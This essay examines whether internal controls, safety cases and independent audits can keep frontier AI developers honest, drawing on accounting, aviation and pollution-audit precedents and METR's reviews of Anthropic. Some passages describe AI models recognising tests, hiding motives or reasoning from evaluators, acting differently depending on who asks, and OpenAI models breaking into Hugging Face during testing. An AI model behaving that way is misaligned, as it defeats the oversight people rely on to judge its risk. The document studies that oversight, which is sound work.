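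Financial reporting is the closest precedent for requiring companies to report on their own internal controls. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, requires managers to assess their company's controls over its accounts. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examined companies that later had to correct published accounts and that had weak controls when they made the errors. Only 32.4% of them reported the weaknesses at the time, and the share fell over the years. The rest, along with their auditors, had declared the controls effective.

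Companies were less likely to admit a weakness if they were larger, needed outside capital, or paid their auditor more for other services. The link with fees raises the question of auditors' conflicts of interest. Companies were more likely to admit a weakness if their auditor put in more effort or if they had recently changed auditor or management. Rice and Weber caution that their findings may not extend to companies whose weak controls never led to a correction of their accounts. Companies that find and fix a weakness early may never need such a correction, so the reports could work better overall than the 32.4% figure suggests.

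Still, a low rate of reporting would make a clean report much less informative. Suppose 20 of 100 AI developers had a serious weakness in their controls and 32.4% of those 20 reported it, while none of the other 80 raised a false alarm. About 93.5 developers would then have clean reports, and about 13.5 of these would have a weakness:

13.5 ÷ 93.5 ≈ 14%

A clean report would have lowered the chance of a serious weakness only from 20% to 14%.

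A follow-up study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu suggests why companies keep quiet about weaknesses in their internal controls. It covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between late 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand (Global Compliance News, *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire*, 2015). Those 134 were more likely to face penalties, according to the American Accounting Association. Managers who have admitted weaknesses can't easily claim later that they did not know. The researchers call for stricter enforcement against companies that conceal weaknesses, but concede that it would be difficult because judging controls involves so much discretion.

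A developer that told California its safety committee had failed would face the same problem, since it would be giving the attorney general evidence. If the state had a 10% chance of discovering the failure anyway and could impose at most $1 million for hiding it, the expected penalty for silence would be at most $100,000. Reporting would be less expensive than silence only if it cost the company less than that, including the cost of bad publicity. Legislators could help by reducing penalties for failures that a company reports promptly and increasing them for failures it conceals.

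### Which of these conditions AI developers face

The programmes differed in several ways at once, so no single feature can explain all the results.

| Programme | Who took part | Outside pressure | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution planning laws | Plants the law covered | Legal duty to plan | Larger falls in toxic releases |
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Members of a trade association | No outside verification, no expulsions | No faster improvement than non-members |
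| Self-policing under the Clean Air Act | Facilities that promised to do it | Varied by facility | More follow-through under close surveillance |
| Reports on financial controls | Companies under Sarbanes-Oxley | Auditors and possible penalties | 32.4% of companies with known weaknesses reported them in time |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Nuclear plant operators | Industry inspections, with a regulator able to close plants | Rees judged it highly successful |

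Measuring results was not enough on its own to make a programme succeed. Bennear's study and King and Lenox's study both used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal record of emissions that plants must report each year. Responsible Care's members therefore had published figures, but they did not outperform other firms. Auditing was not enough either, because auditors had approved most of the weak controls in Rice and Weber's sample. The more successful programmes were backed by a legal duty or a regulator, and their results were visible enough for someone to notice if a firm only pretended to comply.

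Frontier developers have some legal duties, but only the European fines could be a serious cost for companies of this size. The American government has also forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. It did so because of what the models could do, so a better process would not necessarily have prevented this.

Inspection is the larger gap, since none of the three state laws has officials routinely examine how a developer reached a decision. The Illinois audits come closest, but they don't start until 2028. OpenAI's embedded assessors are still a pilot. Investigators with subpoenas usually arrive after something has gone wrong.

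AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. Incident reports and outside tests measure parts of the risk, but no one publishes comparable yearly figures for every developer. The small number of companies should make oversight easier, as it did for nuclear power, but AI developers are under competitive pressure to release new models every few months, which nuclear operators were not under when building reactors, and this makes oversight harder.

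### Evidence that a procedure has force

A company could make its release decisions easier to check by having the committee write down, before the final tests, which results would stop a release, and give that list to someone outside the company. If a result reached one of the listed thresholds and the company went ahead with the launch, it would have to explain what it had learned since writing the list. Staff could still set the thresholds too high for any result to reach, so an expert would have to read the list before the tests began.

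Planted errors would test the reviewers directly. In 2015, ABC News reported that American airport screeners failed to stop mock weapons and explosives in 67 of 70 covert tests. The screeners presumably followed their routine with most of the undercover testers, so an inspector who only checked that screening took place would have found nothing wrong. An outside assessor could give a developer's committee a release file with a serious flaw in it, such as a cyber test in which the model had no hacking tools. If the committee approved 8 out of 10 such files, its approval of real releases would mean little. The planted files would have to look like ordinary ones, and the company would need to keep them separate from any real launch.

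Inspectors could also check whether the procedure holds up under pressure by comparing the weeks after a rival's launch with quieter periods, looking at the time spent on testing and the number of objections that led to changes. If reviews are reliably shorter and objections less successful after rivals' launches, competition is determining how quickly the safety work is done. A committee's decision to delay a release in one of those weeks, when delay costs the company most, is much better evidence of its power than a delay in a quieter period.

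## Whether outsiders can judge a developer's reasoning

A committee with the power to delay a launch can still approve a bad argument. A process standard therefore works only if someone who is outside the company and did not run the tests can tell sound reasoning about risk from reasoning that only looks sound. Safety cases are a good way to test whether outsiders can do this, because they consist of reasoning and outsiders have begun to review some of them.

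### How a safety case is built

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence the company observed, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. In a long case, the main claim depends on smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It considered nine ways a model could contribute to one, such as by sabotaging safety research. It also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4, for instance that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks.

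A developer's case can go wrong when it leaves out an assumption. For example, a developer might claim that its model gives no meaningful help with a certain kind of cyberattack. It reports that the model solved only 3 of 50 test tasks and argues that a model able to help would have solved many more. That argument holds only if the testers drew out the model's full ability, which the developer does not mention.

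| Part of the case | What a file check would see | What a critical reviewer would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: no meaningful help with the attack | A claim that names the model and the attack | Help for whom, and compared with what they could do without the model? |
| Argument: a helpful model would solve many more tasks | A section with the required heading | Could the model help with a part of the attack that the tasks leave out? |
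| Evidence: 3 of 50 tasks solved | A score, a date and a test version | Which three did it solve, and how close did it come on the others? |
| Unstated assumption: testers drew out the model's full ability | Nothing | Did the model have tools and repeated attempts, and did its score rise when it got more of them? |

The case would pass a file check because it is complete and its score is accurate. A reviewer has to ask what else must be true for the conclusion to follow in order to find the missing assumption. Someone who has tested other models, but has not seen this one, would still know that tools can change a score a great deal.

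Long arguments are also weaker than they look. If a case needs five independent steps to hold and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five hold is only:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The conclusion may still be true if a step fails, but the case no longer shows that it is.

METR uses checklists to make developers' hidden assumptions explicit. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm or deny. One was that METR's access to the model was good enough to draw out performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. OpenAI answered a similar checklist for GPT-5, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Once a company has answered in writing, a reviewer can look for evidence that the answer is wrong.

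Most readers have only the public version. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the tests of biological risk in developers' model cards and found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the benchmark results. Benchmarks often come with published sample questions, and they made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other tests, readers had too little information to work out what a score meant.

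### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to Haddon-Cave's 2013 speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. The aircraft's safety case, completed about 18 months earlier, should have identified that danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

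*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people responsible widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. Lack of time does not by itself explain the failure, since the case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's finding as quoted in the London Review of Books.

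BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards on its list "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard was among them. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. The disaster is poor evidence that outsiders cannot judge reasoning, because QinetiQ, whose job was to judge it, had not tried. Even a file check would have helped if someone had counted the open hazards and refused to accept the case until BAE Systems had dealt with them.

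Haddon-Cave was not an engineer, yet he could see that the reasoning was bad. This is encouraging for outside review, but he had expert help and nearly two years, and he knew from the start that the aircraft had burned. Someone reviewing an AI developer's safety case would have to find the flaw before anyone knew which danger mattered.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* also reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of faults he found in many of the ministry's safety cases. They included excessive length, obscure language, a failure to concentrate on the major hazards, and routine outsourcing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Any patient reader can notice the first two, but only an expert who knows the major hazards can see that a case dwells on minor ones. A developer that had an AI model draft its safety case could easily reproduce several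 of these faults.

Another British judge, Lord Cullen, said after a rail disaster that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A regulator cannot make people think about risk by asking for a better template. One of the main results of Haddon-Cave's inquiry was the Military Aviation Authority, a new body set up to regulate and oversee military flying independently, according to DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm.

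### When the author wants the answer to be yes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies partly in the format of safety cases. In a 2011 paper on their use in certification and regulation, she argued that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so. The engineers on the Nimrod were in this position, and so is a developer's safety team a month before a launch. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe.

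Her objection applies to readers as well. A reviewer who reads a fluent argument from start to finish sees the problem as its author framed it, and may never think of a danger the author left out. She also found little evidence that safety cases work, and Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite her paper on the lack of evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a case can include a search for its own faults. They use the term "defeater", from the philosopher John Pollock, for a reason why an argument might fail. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed a method in which engineers list the defeaters for each step and become more confident only as they eliminate them. A defeater can apply to any part of the case. In the cyber example, someone may already have used the model to help with the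 attack, which would contradict the claim. The scoring software may have marked successful attempts as failures, which would make the evidence unreliable. Or the testers may have given the model no tools, in which case the conclusion would not follow even from a correct score.

This moves the author's task in the direction Leveson wants and gives outside readers something specific to examine. But a team that wants to launch can fill the list with doubts that are easy to dismiss. Listing a serious doubt also doesn't ensure that the team will deal with it, since the Nimrod team had written down the fire hazard. If a developer reports that it has eliminated 19 of 20 defeaters, an outsider can't tell from that count how serious the last one is or what doubts never made the list.

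The other reply is to have someone else attack the developer's reasoning. Anthropic published an internal critique of its 2025 report, by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, together with METR's review. A critic who gains credit by finding faults is biased in the opposite direction to the author, so the two can correct each other if the author has to answer. Expecting a critique may also improve the first draft, since experiments suggest that people reason more carefully when they expect questions from a well-informed audience. QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod shows that appointing an independent critic achieves little unless the critic reads the case.

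### How far judges agree

If two competent reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same safety case, the outcome for a developer depends on who reviews it. The closest evidence on whether reviewers can judge reasoning consistently comes from American intelligence agencies. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, Congress required standards for the quality of reasoning in intelligence reports. An office now rates reports on these standards, which include explaining uncertainty, considering alternatives and separating assumptions from facts.

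In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people would give the same report the same rating. They recruited 15 people with experience of marking essays, all of whom had or were studying for a research degree, and trained them for two hours with practice reports. Each then rated 64 reports on invented intelligence problems over four days, using eight criteria adapted from the official scale. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

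| Number of raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

Averaging helps because one rater's harshness or inattention tends to cancel out another's. A standard formula predicts the gain. If *r* is the agreement for one rater, the agreement for the average of *k* raters is:

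*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.366 and six raters, this gives 0.78, almost exactly the observed value. The researchers recommend at least three raters. Dropping the scale's criterion on the use of visual information also improved agreement, raising the figure for three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of raters.

The raters' comments are less reassuring. Some felt that the scale gave marks for including an element rather than for doing it well. "I felt it rewarded just putting headings and separating information," one said. Another complained that a report could score highly without answering the question. Raters also disliked having to give a lower mark to an analyst who explained a probability badly than to one who did not explain it at all. So a scale designed to measure reasoning partly checked whether features were present, much as an artifact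 standard does, and analysts who knew the scale could write for it.

*Better Together* tested whether raters agreed, but not whether the highly rated reports were well reasoned or reached the right answer. An earlier paper, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identifies three assumptions behind the standards: that people can apply them consistently, that they capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. The *Better Together* experiment supports only the first, and only for groups of raters. All 15 raters could have agreed on a report's rating and still been wrong if they had overlooked the same hidden assumption in it.

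A 2010 analysis by Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined 48 studies of journal peer reviewers, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average agreement was 0.34, close to the figure for a single rater of intelligence reports. These reviewers were specialists in the field, so expertise alone does not seem to make people agree.

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran an experiment at NeurIPS, one of machine learning's main conferences, in which two separate committees reviewed the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Each accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so if both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Cortes and Lawrence later compared the reviewers' scores with how often the papers had been cited. The scores predicted citations for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not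 for accepted papers. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

If this carries over to safety cases, outsiders would be more useful for rejecting bad arguments than for ranking decent ones. A regulator could then reasonably block a release over a serious flaw that several reviewers found independently, but should not give much weight to one developer scoring 80 and another 70.

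Reviewers of AI safety cases may agree more than journal reviewers or the raters of intelligence reports did, because they can question the developer. Journal reviewers usually ask questions only in writing, and the raters could not ask any. But reviewers of safety cases may also agree less, because the invented intelligence problems contained all the information needed to solve them, and AI risk problems do not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. Two careful reviewers may therefore disagree because nobody yet knows how much a particular test result should count.

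### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has published reviews of three risk arguments by Anthropic. The first review ran from August to October 2025. Anthropic supplied the full report and its internal critique, some unpublished evidence, and answers to follow-up questions. METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed several steps in the argument.

Outsiders can find gaps in a developer's reasoning, as METR did with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 had not fooled its tests. The argument relied on the claim that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad motive, might be a simple task, which the claim did not cover. METR found this gap largely by reading the argument closely, though unpublished information from Anthropic made it more worrying.

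In another case, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could make the reasoning a misleading guide to the model's behaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but METR would probably have missed the mistake if it had read the report without asking questions.

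METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers. By the time of publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. Employees may also censor themselves in interviews with a reviewer, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. METR had to take some claims on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

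An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had changed the report or supplied more information.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (early 2026), concerned Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but doubted that the tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise that it was being tested. They asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and after Anthropic revised the report, they withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones.

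Some of the answers raised new doubts. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse on it than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to suspect that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. Readers of the public report could not have adjusted their views in either way because they did not have this information.

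### The survey of sixteen employees

The third review gives the clearest example of a conclusion that went further than its evidence. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of the model's ability to work alone were no longer hard enough to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold.

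METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the employee survey is weak evidence that the chance is "very low". The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that the company would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

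Five of the 16 had originally given a more worrying answer. Three had said that the model would probably reach the threshold, and two that it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had misunderstood the question or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations, and Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR (2026) also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and said that Anthropic had miscounted the missing response as a negative one.

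Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR pointed out that a model could greatly speed up research while humans still chose its direction, and that this might also be dangerous.

METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had found the model incapable of such work and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information and might have called some of the flaws critical.

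This matters for any rule that requires an outside review before release, because reviewers can't yet draw on months of public use. Reviewers who had to decide from the report alone would probably have told Anthropic that it had not made its case, even though its conclusion now looks right. A regulator would have to choose between delaying some safe models because they lacked a good supporting argument and approving models on weak arguments.

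METR planned for Anthropic to correct the count and published a second version of its review that assumed the correction. The deeper objections, to the answer options and the focus on full automation, appeared in both versions.

These reviews are good evidence that outsiders can find weak steps in a developer's reasoning, and that a company will sometimes fix them. They are weaker evidence that outsiders would catch a false conclusion, because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all three times and nobody has shown that it was wrong to agree. No second team independently reviewed the same material, so it is unknown how many of METR's objections other reviewers would have shared, or what METR missed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review, but did not.

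A developer might not seek a review when it would be most useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Anthropic's oversight trust could have requested an external review of the company's risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR does not always wait for a company's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives METR's own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

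### A trial with planted flaws

Engineers have used safety cases for decades without settling whether they work. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* asks which research methods could feasibly produce evidence of their effectiveness. To test the narrower question of whether outsiders can judge the reasoning in safety cases, researchers could plant flaws in some of them, just as an assessor could to test a developer's own committee. Several outside teams would then review the same cases without knowing which ones had flaws.

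Medical publishing offers a discouraging precedent. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, reviewers found about three of the nine, and training them made little difference. But each reviewer worked alone and probably spent a few hours on a paper. METR's teams spent weeks on each report and could question the people who wrote it, so they might do much better.

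The organisers could model the flaws on those METR found. One case could contain a miscounted survey, and in another the author could use a claim about complex tasks to dismiss a simple danger. Some teams could get only the public version and others the internal evidence, to measure how much access improves their judgement. Developers could supply cases for retired models to make leaks less harmful. The organisers would also need a panel to examine unexpected objections, because a supposedly sound case may have flaws that nobody planted.

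A small trial would give only a rough estimate of how well a team detects flaws. If the team found 7 of 10 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 35% to 93%. If it found 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to 60% to 79%.

The organisers would have to count false alarms too. Suppose one in ten real safety cases has a serious flaw, and a team catches 70% of flawed cases but also objects to 20% of sound ones. Out of 100 cases, it would reject 7 flawed ones and 18 sound ones, and pass 75, of which 3 would be flawed. The chance of a serious flaw would be 4% in an approved case, compared with 10% across all cases, which is a useful reduction. But most of the rejected cases would be sound, and their developers would need a quick way to answer the objection.

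The trial could also show whether a second review is worth the delay. If two teams each miss 30% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of flaws will be missed by both, but the second team adds nothing if it always misses the same flaws as the first. The few people who now review AI risk arguments tend to read the same research and know one another, so they may miss many of the same flaws. At least one of the teams should come from a field such as aviation or nuclear safety, with AI specialists available to answer its questions.

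## Whether independent auditors prevent gaming

How far auditors prevent gaming depends on what they have to judge, who picks them, who pays them and who checks their work. METR found weak steps in Anthropic's risk arguments because its job was to judge the arguments themselves. In Illinois's audits, the only ones a state law requires, auditors have the easier task of checking whether a company did what it said it would do.

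### Keeping a weak promise

The Illinois audit is a compliance review, which Homewood and colleagues distinguish from an adequacy review of whether a framework is good enough. A developer can pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review. The table describes a hypothetical developer that keeps all four of its commitments on cyber risk. The first two commitments resemble sample controls that Homewood and colleagues suggest a reviewer could mark "yes" or "no".

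| Commitment | What the developer did | Compliance review | Adequacy review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the list of threats every quarter | Held four ten-minute meetings | Kept | Ten minutes is too short to examine new kinds of attack |
| Name two people to monitor the safety case after release | Named two engineers with other full-time duties | Kept | They have no time to monitor anything |
| Add safeguards once a model reaches a "severe" threshold | Set the threshold above anything a model can do | Kept | The safeguards never apply |
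| It "may" consult outside experts before release | Consulted nobody | Kept | No outsider has tested the conclusion |

Even an honest compliance reviewer would miss this developer's gaming and give it a clean report. The review can still catch broken promises that outsiders would never see, such as a skipped committee meeting. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and sometimes told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers.

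Some compliance reviews come closer to judging quality. A reviewer can grade each process on a five-level maturity scale. For a promise to forecast when models will become dangerous, the lowest level means little or no forecasting, the third means that forecasts feed into management's decisions, and the fifth means consistently matching the best forecasters. But the company, or a firm it hires, writes the scale and sets the level the company has to reach. An easier improvement would be for reviewers to list every commitment that was too vague to check. This would at least embarrass developers that write vaguely, which they now have a legal reason to do.

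### When factories chose their own auditors

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The system had safeguards on paper: audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

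Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test the system. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a dangerous air pollutant, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Auditors reported 73% of factories in a narrow band just under the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

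Low audit fees may explain how this happened. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, came under a reformed system with four parts:

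- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year only, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

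False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. False reporting did continue, though, since auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the engineers found 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at factories under the reformed system, so the improvement was not simply due to more honest firms taking part.

The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings vary from factory to factory). Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution and the rise in the share of readings within the legal limits were both too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because it depends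 partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If nobody re-checked the readings, a factory could offset the auditor's higher pay with a bribe, and re-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win business. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay may have contributed. But every reformed factory got that change at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.

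Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and a pollution reading is much easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI model. The study still shows that certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence were not enough to keep auditors honest while the factories hired them. It also shows that honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten factories in the study had its water or electricity cut off, but in Illinois a bad audit result is not in itself a violation.

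### How much an audit can establish

An honest auditor can report only what it was able to see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors' access at each level could include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, decision records and staff interviews, with greater access at higher levels.

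| Level | Access and scope | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides, usually about one system | The system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | The best of current practice, proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader judgement of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
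| AAL-3 | All relevant systems, processes and risks | A company-wide judgement that takes less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough access to test for deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot audits to make the top two levels technically possible and affordable. AAL-4 is difficult because the auditor would have to know that the company had handed over every relevant record and had no undisclosed model or training run. Auditors may also need to examine a model's weights, and Homewood and colleagues think doing this safely will require better privacy-protecting technology.

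Models may also respond differently depending on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments from August 2026 in which the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the apparent asker. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI labs more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do. A company could therefore give an auditor full and honest access to a model that behaves differently with everyone else.

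Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole organisations because they think risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and how a company makes decisions. Testing a single model can give the wrong impression of all three. An audit limited to released products would also miss harm done by models that are not on sale, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For example, a conclusion about a model's safeguards would expire when the developer changed them.

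Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and could gain work from its proposals. That is a reason to examine its case for more auditing carefully, but it gives little reason to question its admission that half the scale is out of reach.

### Who will hire the auditors

Both large upcoming American auditing schemes let developers choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's old system let factories choose theirs.

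| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineers, for 20% of readings |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No routine re-checks |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody specified |

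Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor with a fixed fee can still worry about losing next year's contract. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, especially in concentrated markets, and that small firms may feel this pressure most because one client can supply much of their income. Only a handful of companies will need a frontier AI audit, so an auditor that offends one of them could lose a sizeable part of the market.

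The accord leaves even more open. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), an outside auditor or evaluator must assess whether a company's internal controls are working, and an independent board committee must receive the auditor's reports. "Working" could mean more than compliance if the auditor checks whether the controls reduce risk. But *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or agree on an audit scope that excludes its largest risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but that does not change the gaps in the accord.

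*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance. An auditor hired at the end of December would have a month at most to work, so the committees may have little outside evidence to review at their first meetings.

Anthropic has gone furthest in naming its evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR's team gets access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The lack of a veto is an improvement on METR's two earlier reviews of 2026, which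 Anthropic could have blocked. METR is also one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot, so two rival developers already share an assessor.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its agreement with Accenture is a difficult case for that rule. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has an interest in AI having a good reputation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. A pooled fund is one of Gujarat's four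 reforms. Random assignment of auditors is another, and developers could set it up among themselves without waiting for a law.

### What California and Virginia add

Three states passed measures on AI auditors in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois requires third-party audits. Under California's SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations". A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which lawmakers could take up in early 2027.

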